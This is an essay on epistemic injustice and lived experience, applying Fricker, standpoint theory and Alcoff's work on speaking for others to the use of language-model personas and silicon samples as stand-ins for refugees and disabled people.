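# Epistemic injustice, lived experience and AI stand-ins for the people they describe

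## What is epistemic injustice, and what is an AI stand-in?

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the term this meaning in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, and other writers have since applied it to medicine, law and education, and more recently to artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies and aid bodies now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions as a refugee or a disabled person would, where they might once have asked such people themselves.

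A model is an AI stand-in when someone uses its output in place of answers they would otherwise have sought from people. Critics say this continues a long history of discounting what marginalised groups report about their own lives. Supporters say stand-ins are faster and cheaper and could spare people painful questions. Judging the criticism requires knowing what Fricker's term "epistemic injustice" covers and how a model is made to produce answers in the role of a refugee.

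### Testimonial injustice

Fricker describes two basic forms of epistemic injustice. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves because of prejudice about who the speaker is. Her fullest real example is in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* (2012). On 22 April 1993, Stephen Lawrence, who was eighteen, and his friend Duwayne Brooks, both Black, were waiting at a bus stop in Greenwich, London. One of a gang of white teenagers called out racist abuse from across the road. The gang then surrounded Lawrence and stabbed him, and Brooks watched him bleed to death before the ambulance came.

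Brooks was the chief witness and a victim of the attack himself. The police who reached the scene assumed there had been a fight and treated him as part of the trouble. Sir William Macpherson, who led the later inquiry into the investigation, found that the officers did not energetically follow up what Brooks told them. Brooks knew where the attackers had gone, yet nobody suggested taking him along to search the area. The only senior officer there before the ambulance arrived did not try to find out from him what had happened. On Fricker's reading, the officers mistook his shock for hostility because they saw him through a racial stereotype. The police lost evidence they needed, and Brooks suffered what Fricker calls an insult to him as a giver of knowledge. She argues that because the ability to reason is part of what gives human beings their value, treating someone as less of a knower means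 treating them as less of a human being.

Fricker does not call every misjudgment of someone's credibility an injustice. In *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of the 2007 book, she imagines a specialist in ethics who looks up a new acquaintance on the web, finds his name under medical sciences, and assumes he is a doctor. When he criticises a theory in her field, the specialist gives his view little weight. He is in fact an ethicist employed by a medical school, so she has underrated him, but innocently. Fricker then supposes that the mistake came from a hopelessly careless search. She still finds no testimonial injustice, because the specialist has been stupid but has not demeaned him.

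For Fricker, an error becomes an injustice when it comes from prejudice, above all identity prejudice, which is directed at a person as a member of a social type. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Epistemic Injustice* explains her idea of prejudice with the case of Solomon, a boy from a small rural community who grows up believing that women are poor at abstract thought. Nothing around him contradicts the belief, so he is mistaken but not irrational. If he then studies beside very able women at university and still keeps the belief, out of some ill feeling towards women, it becomes a prejudice in Fricker's sense. Such prejudice need not be conscious or hostile. She allows that a man who silences a woman by invoking "female intuition" may mean it kindly, and that stereotypes can sway people who sincerely reject them.

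Identity prejudice also tends to affect a person in many parts of life. An author whose journal referees dislike a certain research method meets prejudice in only one setting, whereas prejudice about race or gender turns up at school, at work and in court. In Fricker and Law's *Think Interview* (2023), Fricker tells the philosopher Stephen Law that she calls this wider prejudice systematic, and that it is the kind that connects epistemic injustice to wider oppression.

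Not everyone accepts that testimonial injustice requires prejudice. In *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, McWilliams reviews an objection by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. People who mix mostly with each other come to share a picture of the world, and what outsiders say may then make no sense to them. Members of a privileged group that keeps to itself can therefore discount everyone else's testimony without any ill will. Fricker has conceded that testimonial injustice can be structural, but only where the speaker never gets to speak. Once someone has spoken and a listener has judged them less credible, she thinks the prejudice lies between those two people.

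The dispute matters for machines because it is at best unclear whether a language model could have the ill feeling that Fricker's definition mentions, and a researcher who uses one may only want to save money. Hummel (2026) argues in *Privilege Under Review*, a paper on AI in medicine, that anyone who alleges epistemic injustice must show that prejudice, or whatever else their theory makes essential, was involved. Doctors who trust a program over a patient may only be showing automation bias, a general tendency to defer to machines. That can be a serious fault, but on Hummel's view it is not by itself clearly an epistemic injustice. On Anderson's view, it could be one even without prejudice.

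### Hermeneutical injustice

In Fricker's other form, hermeneutical injustice, a person cannot make an experience understood, by others or sometimes even by themselves, because the shared concepts developed without people like them. The standard example is Carmita Wood, who began work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells her story from earlier histories. Five years after she started, Wood became the first woman to work as an administrative assistant there, which brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. He brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers, and stood where she could see him making suggestive movements with his hand in his pocket. The stress gave her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She resigned in 1974, after the university turned down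 her request for a transfer.

Wood then applied for unemployment benefits, and an official asked why she had left. She could find no words for it beyond "personal" reasons. The New York Department of Labor rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went for help to Lin Farley, a former colleague who ran a women's discussion group. Every woman in the group turned out to have a similar story. They decided to hold a public meeting, and to advertise it they needed a name for the way the professor had behaved. They settled on "sexual harassment".

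Many people struggle for words without suffering an injustice. Fricker explains the difference by who gets to shape the common stock of concepts, meaning those that nearly anyone can use and expect nearly anyone else to understand. Some groups contribute too little to that stock because they hold fewer of the positions in law, journalism, universities and elsewhere from which new terms spread. Fricker calls these groups "hermeneutically marginalised". Women in 1974 were such a group, and that is why, as Clanchy puts the argument, the harm to Wood was unfair and not merely unlucky. The gap also hurt Wood more than the professor, who lacked the phrase too but didn't need it.

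Philosophers disagree about how much Wood herself failed to understand. Fricker's book presents her as confused about her own experience. Owens (2019), in *Assymetric Epistemic Labor as Hermeneutical Injustice*, reports philosopher Rebecca Mason's reply that a woman who appeals a ruling and seeks out feminist activists does not look mystified. Berenstain (2020), in *White Feminist Gaslighting*, adds evidence from the transcript of Wood's hearing, where she called the professor a "dirty old man" who treated women as "inferior beings". Wood had also complained to the man's superior before she left, without success. The new phrase did not end the resistance at once. *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, a press release of 3 April 1975 by Working Women United, the group that formed around her case, describes the ruling against her as finding that sexual harassment was not good cause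 for leaving a job. This is the campaigners' wording, and the officials may have put it differently.

Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, answers that her theory always allowed for groups who fully understand their experience among themselves but cannot make an employer or a police officer understand it. She still presents Wood's case as one of real confusion. The evidence from the hearing counts against this, though Owens fairly points out in Fricker's defence that even if Wood understood a good deal, she had to work out for herself what a culture with better concepts would have taught her. Hardly anyone disputes the failure at the benefits office, and that failure is enough to make the example work.

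### The charge that the idea was not new

Another complaint concerns the idea's origins, since Black feminist writers had set out similar themes long before 2007. McWilliams quotes Sojourner Truth's 1867 observation that there was a great stir about the rights of Black men but "not a word about the colored women". In 1892, Anna Julia Cooper described the Black woman as the one voiceless note in the South. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins later described "controlling images", stereotypes of Black women that lead others to reject their testimony. The philosopher Kristie Dotson warns that a "rhetoric of beginnings", which presents a later book as the start of the subject, would erase such work.

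Berenstain makes this criticism most forcefully. She argues that Fricker's account treats sexual harassment at work as something nobody properly understood until a group at Cornell named it, when Black women in domestic service had analysed it for generations. She quotes Nancy White, who had worked for pay for more than sixty-four years and told an interviewer that white men pursued Black girls because no one could stop them. Berenstain concludes that a theory about failing to treat people as knowers itself fails to treat women of colour as knowers. She also objects that Fricker's account analyses harassment by gender alone, and so misses how race and immigration status expose some women to far more of it than others.

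In her conversation with Law, Fricker says that many people had described the experience of being disbelieved because of prejudice in other settings, and that she aimed to give it a theory in the language of analytic philosophy. This is a narrower claim than having discovered the experience, but it does not answer the complaint about whom the book left out. Her definitions are still useful, and most of the later argument uses her vocabulary.

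### How a language model comes to answer as someone

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. They first train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word from the text before it. Predicting well requires using clues about who seems to be writing, because a night nurse describing her shift tends to continue a sentence differently from a hedge-fund manager. The model comes to reflect such differences. Developers then use sample answers and people's ratings of its replies to tune the model until it behaves as a polite and helpful assistant.

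In a persona prompt, a user instructs such a model to answer as a particular kind of person. The user might describe a 34-year-old Syrian woman living in a camp in Jordan, then ask about access to clean water. The woman need not exist, and the model does not look up what any particular refugee said. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the description and question, and a program draws one at random using those probabilities, so the answer may differ each time. To imitate a survey of 500 people, a researcher can write 500 descriptions with varied ages, incomes and opinions, ask the same questions after each, and tabulate the answers as if real respondents had given them.

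A digital twin uses detailed data about one real person, such as a long interview or years of survey answers. The developer can put this material in the prompt, have the program retrieve the relevant parts for each question, or train the model further on it. Although the person answered the original questions, the twin's answers to new ones are not theirs, and they may never learn that anyone asked.

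### Silicon samples and what came after

The best-known starting point for work on AI stand-ins is *Out of One, Many* (2023), by the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the backgrounds of thousands of real respondents to large American surveys. In one study, they turned each respondent's race, age, party and other traits into a short first-person description that ended with an unfinished sentence about how the speaker had voted, and the model completed it. They called the resulting sets of answers "silicon samples".

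The text on which a model trains does not represent the population, because some people write far more of it than others. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the mix of backgrounds from the surveys and only the answers from the model. If *b* is a background and *v* a vote, the model supplies *P(v | b)*, the probability of that vote given that background, and the surveys supply *P(b)*, the share of people who have that background. Multiplying the two and adding up over all backgrounds gives an estimate for the whole population. This corrects the mix of people in the sample but not the answers the model gives for each background, so the method depends on *P(v | b)* being close to the truth.

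Others soon took the idea well beyond elections. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed sixteen prominent "substitution proposals", its term for plans to have models fill the roles of human participants. The proposals, thirteen of them papers or technical reports and three commercial products, covered psychology, survey research, marketing, user research (the study of how people use a product) and the labelling of data for other AI systems. One team rewrote the materials of an earlier user study as prompts and analysed the model's output as they would have analysed participants' replies. Another estimated that labelling by model costs about a thirtieth of what workers on an online platform charge. In 2025, researchers at the United Nations University also tried out a public avatar called Amina, a fictional Sudanese refugee whom visitors could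 question about her life.

Fourteen of the sixteen proposals gave speed or scale as a reason, and eight gave cost. Agnew and colleagues found ten of them broadly in favour of substitution and one broadly against, though they chose the sample for its visibility and do not present it as complete. The only motive they recorded for Argyle and colleagues was to increase the diversity of the data. So the work that gave silicon samples their name aimed at inclusion, though it also suggested using models "prior to or in the absence of human data".

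Supplementing human participants with a model is different from replacing them. Researchers who supplement participants still ask the people described and use the model's output only to add to their answers, while researchers who replace participants do not ask them. Uses of AI stand-ins also differ in how much they involve people's knowledge of their own lives. A model that labels photographs of traffic lights displaces paid work but hardly any testimony, while a model that describes life in a refugee camp covers something that some people know at first hand. Who might be wronged differs too. A digital twin represents one identifiable person, but a persona prompt usually does not, so any wrong would have to be to the group it describes or to the members whom someone would otherwise have asked. The question is whether using a model's answer in place of a person's wrongs that person, or that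 person's group, as knowers.

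## What weight should a person's account of their own life carry?

Ignoring someone wrongs them as a knower only if they know something about the subject. The charge against AI stand-ins therefore depends on the idea of lived experience, meaning what a person knows about a situation from having been in it rather than from studying or observing it. People who appeal to lived experience often conflate three claims about it.

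One claim is that people know facts about their own circumstances that outsiders do not. A wheelchair user may know which station lift breaks down most weeks and which staff will fetch a ramp, while the planner who wrote the station's access policy does not. Outsiders could learn these things but seldom have a reason to look.

A person may also know what an experience is like. In a 1982 thought experiment, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she finally sees something red, she seems to learn something. If she does, study alone cannot teach a person who has never fled a war everything that a refugee knows about fleeing one. Some philosophers answer that Mary gains only the ability to recognise and imagine red, and no new information. Even on their view, a person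 who has not had the experience lacks something.

The remaining claim is that people have a moral right to be asked about matters that concern their own lives, however much or little they know. An outsider who knows more can defeat the claim about facts, but that knowledge does not cancel the right. A defendant may address the court even when the judge has better evidence from elsewhere. The disability movement makes a demand of this kind with its slogan "Nothing about us without us", and the demand would stand even if every disabled person knew less about their condition than their doctor.

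### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory tries to explain why people low in a social order might see parts of it better than those above them. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock set out an early full version of it in 1983, adapting an idea from Marx. He held that workers could understand capitalism in a way owners could not, because workers suffered its harms. Hartsock argued that the work of feeding, cleaning and raising children gives women a similar vantage point. People who never do this work can hardly notice that others are doing it.

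Patricia Hill Collins called Black women who cleaned white families' homes "outsiders within", because they watched these families up close without belonging to them. In the tradition she described, people who have lived through something are more believable about it than people who have only read about it. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) repeats a story that Collins quotes. A child complains that a statue must be wrong because everybody knows a man can't whip a lion, and her mother reminds her that the man made the statue.

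The philosopher Sandra Harding turned standpoint theory into advice for scientists. Researchers from similar backgrounds can check each other's measurements, but they will probably miss an assumption they all share. Harding called neutrality "weak objectivity" when it leaves such assumptions unexamined. For "strong objectivity", she asked researchers to examine their own relation to the people they study, and to start their research from the lives of people whom institutions serve badly.

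Standpoint epistemology, stated carefully, is a modest theory. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò gives a textbook version: knowledge is socially situated, marginalised people have some advantages in gaining some kinds of it, and research should reflect this. He credits the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright with showing that these claims follow from ordinary empiricism plus a minimally plausible account of how social position affects what people look for and find. Davis (2018), in *On Epistemic Appropriation*, describes one way the advantage arises. Many concepts develop inside a community and reach outsiders late, if at all, so an outsider who reads everything published about a group may still lack words that its members use daily.

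Standpoint theorists also hold that nobody gets a standpoint automatically by belonging to a group. Táíwò takes the point from the philosopher Briana Toole, who says that a person's social position only puts them in a position to know. The advantage comes from deliberate, concerted struggle, such as the "consciousness raising" groups in which women compared their experiences. The women who met with Carmita Wood each already had a story, but they saw the pattern only when they met. Alison Wylie, a philosopher of science, has likewise argued that standpoint theory should assume neither that the members of a group share an essence nor that oppressed people automatically know better. Whether a given standpoint helps with a given question has to be investigated.

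This supports the claim about facts, but with a condition that both sides of the argument over AI stand-ins can easily overlook. A person who ticks boxes in an online survey reports from a social position but may never have had the chance to work out a standpoint. Standpoint theory gives a stronger reason for bringing people together and letting them question the survey than for collecting more of their answers.

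### Speaking for others

Linda Alcoff's *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. It opens with three true stories. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote semi-fictional first-person accounts of Indigenous women's lives. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Indigenous writers asked her to move over because her books disempowered Indigenous authors, and she agreed. After Manuel Noriega overturned Panama's 1989 election, President Bush declared that the Panamanian people wanted Noriega out, and then planned an invasion. At Alcoff's university, a distinguished theorist who had been asked to discuss the politics of postmodernism said that as a white man he could not speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives. He lectured on architecture instead, which disappointed an audience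 that included many white women and members of oppressed minorities.

Alcoff traces the unease about speaking for others to two beliefs. One is that a speaker's social position affects the meaning and truth of what they say, and that no speaker can escape this effect. The other is that privileged people have often worsened the oppression of less privileged people by speaking on their behalf. Cameron's critics objected to the effects of her books and never questioned her intentions.

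Alcoff then considers some simple rules and finds each inadequate. One is that people should speak only for groups they belong to, but it is unclear how narrowly to define the groups, or whether a white woman may speak for all women. Alcoff herself, who is half white and half Panamanian mestiza, belongs to several conflicting groups, none of them straightforwardly. Another rule is that people should speak only for themselves, but then those with the most influence would never use it against injustices that fall on others. She also does not want to condemn everyone who speaks for others, such as Rigoberta Menchú, who speaks for Indigenous Guatemalans. The difficulty is deciding when speaking for others is acceptable.

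Speaking *about* people instead of *for* them does not avoid the problem. An advocate has to describe the people she speaks for, and her description may take the place of what they would have said. In both cases, Alcoff argues, the speaker interprets who those people are and what they need. Others may act on that interpretation, and their decisions can affect the people described even if those people never hear of it.

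The weakest step in Alcoff's essay is its claim about truth. *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, reconstructs her argument as saying that who is speaking helps to determine what they have said, and that what they have said determines whether it is true. The first part is clearly right for "I am hungry", which means something different depending on who says it. But it does not follow that Bush's sentence about the Panamanian people was false because Bush said it. They may well have wanted Noriega gone. His position changed how the sentence was used, because coming from him it helped to justify an invasion. Alcoff's worry about harm therefore does not depend on her stronger thesis about truth.

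Alcoff does not conclude from this that people should never speak for others, because silence also has effects and some people cannot speak for themselves. Those who retreat from speaking for others may simply want to avoid criticism. A 2022 UNC essay about the protests in Iran quotes her judgement that retreat only lets people "avoid responsibility and accountability" for their effects on others. She instead offers four guidelines. People should examine why they want to speak, openly consider how their own position bears on what they say, remain accountable for it, and look at the actual or probable effects of their words. Permission also matters. It was not arrogant for Alcoff's partner to speak for her in the delivery room, because she had asked for this.

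Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak had asked a related question in her 1988 essay *Can the Subaltern Speak?* By "subaltern" she meant people whom a society shuts out of every means of getting a hearing. British officials in India justified their ban on widow burning as a rescue of the women, while Indian defenders of the custom said the women wanted to die. Spivak found almost no record of what the widows said. She also told of Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926 after failing to carry out a political killing. Bhaduri waited until she was menstruating so that nobody would blame an illicit pregnancy, but her family later attributed her death to an illicit love affair. Her case shows that asking people for their account does little good if the listeners have already decided what it means. Alcoff draws on Spivak in recommending that people speak *with* and *to*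 others, wherever conditions allow, before they speak for them.

### Blindfolds, borrowed wheelchairs and relatives

Disabled people have long dealt with human stand-ins. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, recall a history of research that blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind people. They point out that blindfolded participants do not interact with the world as blind people do. A blindfolded person has had a few minutes to learn skills that a blind person may have had decades to learn, such as using a cane and reading a street by its sounds.

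Teachers and campaigners use the same technique to raise awareness, and researchers have tested this use more. In *Crip For A Day*, Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017) ran two experiments with undergraduates, some of them disabled. In one, they randomly assigned 60 students to stations that simulated dyslexia, hearing loss or impaired mobility. In the other, held in a laboratory, 50 more students each went through simulations of low vision, hearing loss and dyslexia. The students answered questions about their mood and attitudes before and after the simulations.

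In both experiments, students felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless afterwards, and more at risk of becoming disabled themselves. They also felt warmer towards disabled people. But their attitudes to interacting with disabled people did not improve, and in the laboratory they became more uncomfortable about it and expressed more pity. They were no more willing than before to interview disabled students for a project on accessibility. Yet participants reported a better understanding of "what the disability experience is like".

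Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015) propose in *Stumbling in Their Shoes* that simulations highlight the first difficulties of becoming disabled and so make disabled people look less adaptable than they are. People who had simulated blindness judged blind people less capable of living independently, according to VICE's *Blindfolding People Doesn’t Help Them Understand Blind People*. Arielle Silverman, who led the study and is blind, connects the result with "impact bias" in the National Federation of the Blind's *The Impact of Disability Simulations*. Impact bias is people's tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect how they feel. A sighted person imagining blindness thinks of the frightening first moments in the dark.

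A simulation also leaves out how other people and buildings contribute to a disability. CU Boulder's report on the blindfold study noted that the built world and social environments are not designed for disabled people. A blindfold also cannot reproduce years of employers' doubts. The University of Illinois' *Our Stance on Empathic Modeling/Disability Simulations/Immersive Experiences* adds that a student can hand back a borrowed wheelchair. It puts the share of invisible disabilities at the university at 75 to 80 per cent, and students learn nothing about those from using a wheelchair.

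Putting oneself in another's place does sometimes work. *The Perils of Playing Blind*, another publication of the National Federation of the Blind, describes a study in which people watched a man wolfing down cheeseburgers and judged him less harshly if they were hungry. In another study, brief bursts of pain strengthened people's opposition to torture. Simulation may work less well for blindness because blindness usually lasts a long time and people learn to live with it, whereas hunger and pain are short states that nearly everyone knows. *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs* (Ma and Mak, 2022), however, describes earlier findings on whether disability simulations reduce prejudice as equivocal.

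The experiments by Nario-Redmond and colleagues were small and measured feelings and attitudes. They did not compare blindfolded people's answers with blind people's, so they do not show how wrong a blindfolded research participant would be. They do give good reason to distrust the feeling of having understood, since the students gained that feeling along with more pity and discomfort.

Relatives who speak for autistic people are much better informed than a student in a blindfold. A mother may have watched her son for thirty years and know things about his sleep or health that he has never noticed. But according to Wang and colleagues, medical treatment, which relatives and carers may favour, has taken priority over the accommodations and reduced stigma that autistic people prefer. Autism affects relatives too, in different ways, and what they want for the autistic person can be hard to separate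 from what would make their own lives easier. When an autistic person does not speak and cannot fill in a questionnaire, a relative may be the best advocate available. Under Alcoff's guidelines, the relative should say whose wishes she is reporting and keep looking for a way to let the person answer.

### When members disagree or misjudge their own lives

Some deaf people value cochlear implants, which can give them access to sound, while others see the devices as a threat to communities that use sign language. If insiders know best, this disagreement raises the question of which insiders to believe.

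Disagreement among deaf people only slightly weakens the claim about facts. People on both sides can know things about clinics and schools that hearing people miss, but when they contradict each other about a fact, their being deaf doesn't settle which of them is right. The claim about what the experience is like still holds, but it has to cover many experiences of being deaf. The right to be asked becomes harder for researchers to satisfy, because asking one deaf person does not amount to asking the others.

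Organisations often forget that one member of a group doesn't necessarily speak for the rest. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom everyone treats as speaking for all Black people. Townsend and Lupin describe people who are still treated as a group's spokesperson even though neither they nor the group accept the role, and they keep saying so.

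A harder objection is that people can be wrong about their own lives. *The methodological is political*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, argues that women in deeply sexist societies tend to experience the limits placed on them as natural and appropriate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of women who had post-partum depression before doctors recognised it, and who had no adequate concept for what was happening to them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and argues that people are unreliable even about their current conscious experience, for instance about how much of what they see is in sharp focus.

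Standpoint theorists can accept most of this, since they never held that insight comes automatically. The claim about facts has to be narrowed. A new mother in 1950 could say that she had not slept and could not stop crying, but she was a poor authority on the cause. If Schwitzgebel is right, people can also be mistaken about how an experience feels. But outsiders have no better access to the feeling, and the blindfold studies suggest that they make errors of their own. The right to be asked is unaffected, because it never depended on being correct. It entitles people to a hearing, but the listener may still disagree.

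### Who gets asked

Táíwò accepts the core of standpoint theory but criticises a common way of practising it, which he calls deference, of letting whoever in the room belongs to the relevant group speak. He begins with Helen, a freelance journalist who offered to hand him a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. The story involved a kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood that neither of them had grown up in. Táíwò is a professor whose Nigerian parents entered the United States under rules that favoured skilled workers. He writes that if he had come from such a neighbourhood, he and Helen probably would not have been on the phone.

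He argues more generally that access to influential rooms depends on schooling, money and immigration law, so the members of a marginalised group who get in tend to differ from the rest in the ways that matter. By his figures, about 112,000 Nigerian Americans hold advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. Deferring to the person in the room then encourages what he calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged people control its political agenda and resources. It also gives those who defer an excuse for not doing the work themselves. He says that people who call for listening to the most affected seldom mean that they will set up calls to refugee camps.

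He also doubts that suffering teaches much, writing that "oppression is not a prep school". He accepts that it can build something, especially when people reflect on it together, but he would bet that it destroys more often.

His better model is Flint, Michigan, where the city changed its water source in 2014. Within a month residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling water. The state's environmental agency, which had a team of fifty trained scientists, insisted the water was safe and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents joined with outside scientists, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and proved the report fraudulent. They had known something was wrong before officials admitted it, but it took laboratory tests to show that the problem was lead.

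Táíwò concedes that deference often improves on what went before and may be the best available choice if nobody can change who is in the room, as when a committee meets tomorrow. But his criticism still implies that sharing a category with someone is not enough to know the facts or what an experience is like. Helen could not tell from Táíwò's race whether he knew the neighbourhood. The right to be asked remains, but honouring it means reaching people outside the room, which takes time and money.

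### Does authority harden identity?

If a blind woman speaks with authority *because she is blind*, her listeners may conclude that blindness explains how she thinks about everything. Philosophers call this essentialising, treating an identity as a fixed trait that determines how a person thinks or talks. Salkin raises this worry about "knowledge arguments", her term for arguments that group members make better representatives because they know more. According to Stanford University, she accepts that some information may be easier to acquire from a particular social position, but asks whether such arguments reinforce the assumption that all members of certain groups share an essential identity.

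This objection applies most strongly to the phrase "what it is like to be a woman", which suggests one answer when there are billions. The idea behind the phrase can still be defended if it is limited to a narrower experience that particular people have had, such as giving birth in a refugee camp. The claim about facts needs less revision. A planner can ask people who use a station in wheelchairs about that station without needing a theory of how wheelchair users think. A right to be asked can likewise rest on how a decision affects someone, whatever group they belong to.

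Salkin also warns that members of marginalised groups may end up having to do all the explaining. A right to be asked therefore has to include the freedom to decline. The blind woman may have answered the same questions many times already and may prefer to talk about something else.

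## How could an AI stand-in wrong people as knowers?

Suppose an aid agency wants to know whether families in a refugee camp can fetch water safely after dark. It could pay for forty interviews through interpreters. Instead, without anyone in the camp hearing about it, a staff member writes 400 persona prompts describing mothers, teenagers and elderly men in the camp, runs them through a language model overnight, and puts the percentages in a report.

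People who call this an epistemic injustice may have several complaints in mind. The agency did not ask the residents. It relied on a model whose developers had used refugees' writing as raw material. The model's training text may not have contained the ideas the residents needed to explain their situation. And the staff may have trusted the output more than they should have. Each complaint depends on different facts, so some may be sound even if others are not.

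### People whom nobody asks

*Silence and Institutional Prejudice* distinguishes two things the police did to Duwayne Brooks, the witness to Stephen Lawrence's murder. They did not properly hear him when he spoke, and for the most part they did not bother to ask him. Fricker describes him as "pre-emptively silenced" and counts this as a central form of testimonial injustice. Although a listener who never asks has no answer to doubt, a low opinion of the speaker has already influenced the decision about whose word is worth seeking.

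Pre-emptive silencing is hard to notice because the people silenced may not know there was a question. A woman whose colleagues ignore her suggestion at a meeting knows that she made it, but the camp's residents don't know that anyone wanted the information they could have given. Besides the chance to inform, they may also lose a chance to contest wrongful treatment. Fricker argues that people are politically free only if they can do this, and that they can't do it without a fair hearing. A resident who talks to an interviewer about water might mention that a guard demands money at the tap. A persona prompt could also produce a sentence about a corrupt guard, but nobody would have made a complaint and there would be no real guard to investigate.

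On Fricker's account, failing to ask someone silences them only if the reason is prejudice. A poll of 1,000 people leaves out millions without wronging them. The agency's case resembles Brooks's if its staff think that refugees exaggerate to get more aid, or that they would all say much the same thing, but not if the staff have simply run out of money. One clue to their reason is whom they still ask. An agency that telephones its donors but simulates its refugees should explain the difference, though the explanation may be innocent, since donors speak the staff's language and are easy to reach.

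### Informants and sources

Fricker borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edward Craig to explain what is wrong with testimonial injustice. According to *Varieties of testimonial injustice*, Craig imagined a simple community whose members have no concept of knowledge but need true beliefs about their surroundings. They can look for themselves or rely on somebody better placed, such as a person up a tree who can see a predator coming. Craig called such a person an informant and asked what the community would want from one.

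An informant tells people things, while a source of information is anything from which people can work things out. A guest who says it is raining is an informant, but a guest who comes in with a dripping umbrella is a source even if she says nothing. Everyone is sometimes treated as a source, usually harmlessly, as when a doctor takes a patient's temperature. Fricker objects when prejudice leads people to treat someone as a *mere* source, which she calls epistemic objectification. She compares the victim to a felled tree whose age can be read from its rings.

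The comparison fits how developers use text. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair posts a warning on a forum about a broken station lift. She is an informant to the people who read it. A developer then includes the post in a model's training text, which very slightly changes the model's internal numbers. Later, a transport company prompts the model to answer as a wheelchair user, and her post may slightly influence the output. Unlike an informant, she cannot add that the lift now works, object that the company has asked the wrong question, or decline to help.

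Developers treat bankers' posts the same way, however, so training a model does not by itself single out disabled people or refugees. Historians also read dead people's letters for things the writers never meant to reveal, and few people think this insults the dead, but historians can't ask the writers instead. The charge of objectification is stronger against the transport company than against the developer, because the company had a question that living people could have answered. Even then, Fricker's version of the charge applies only if the company was prejudiced.

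Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, argues that developers commit a kind of testimonial injustice when they train models on text from the internet without crediting its writers. This seems the wrong label, since nobody has doubted what the writers said. Another term in his taxonomy, "epistemic labor invalidation", fits better. It covers work that goes into making knowledge and then disappears from view, and his example is the data labeling that people in poorer countries do for AI companies.

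### Ideas that have not reached the text

If a language model trained on everything in print in early 1974 had been given a persona prompt describing Carmita Wood and asked why she had left her job, it might well have answered "personal reasons", much as Wood did at the benefits office. Language models produce new combinations of words, so it could have put "sexual" and "harassment" together by chance. But somebody would still have had to recognise that this phrase, among thousands of others, named what had happened to Wood.

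Some ideas exist but seldom reach a model. Communities may not publish the words they use daily, and developers may discard text that contains them. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of C4, a large collection of web pages. A filter meant to remove harmful content from it also removed African American English and LGBTQ text. *The Gendered, Epistemic Injustices of Generative AI* (2025) similarly argues that gaps in the data keep women's experiences at the margins of shared knowledge.

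How much this matters depends on the question. Hummel, writing about medicine, distinguishes between deciding what the problem is and solving it. He says patients' experience can be indispensable for deciding what the problem is, while the main question about a tool for solving it is whether the tool is accurate and improves care. The same distinction applies in the camp. "How many households fetch water after dark?" is a fixed question, so a model's estimate can be judged on its accuracy. "What is wrong with the water supply?" leaves open what counts as a problem, and the answer may be something no one has published.

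Critics also face the difficulty that, until a new idea has won acceptance, outsiders cannot be sure whether people who say they are misunderstood have suffered an injustice or are pleading for special treatment (Christman 2012, *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”*). Christman's example is people who want surgeons to amputate a healthy limb because it does not feel like part of them, and who say doctors have not properly heard them. He is undecided about their claim and thinks only a full public discussion can settle it.

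Nobody can list the ideas a model lacks if those ideas have yet to emerge, so this form of the charge is nearly impossible to prove at the time. But Christman's argument also gives a reason to keep asking people, because if only discussion can show whether a complaint is justified, the people complaining have to be part of that discussion.

### Believing the model too much

Credibility excess means believing a speaker more than they deserve. Fricker did not at first regard this as a testimonial injustice. A doctor may find it a burden when patients trust her on matters outside her training, but they have not insulted her as a knower.

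The philosopher José Medina replied that credibility is comparative. In the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the jurors disbelieve Tom Robinson, the Black defendant, partly because they believe a white accuser too readily. *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice*, which is about witnesses in criminal trials, uses the term "transferred epistemic harm" for cases where a wrong in judging one speaker mainly hurts another. Medina's point applies easily to AI stand-ins, whether or not the model is a knower, because believing the model too readily harms the people who would have contradicted it.

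Emmalon Davis, also a philosopher, argued that credibility excess can wrong the person who receives it, as when a flattering stereotype leads listeners to treat one member of a group as its spokesperson. Persona prompts encourage a similar mistake. Someone who would take one refugee's word as the view of refugees in general may do the same with a fictional refugee, who has no lived experience.

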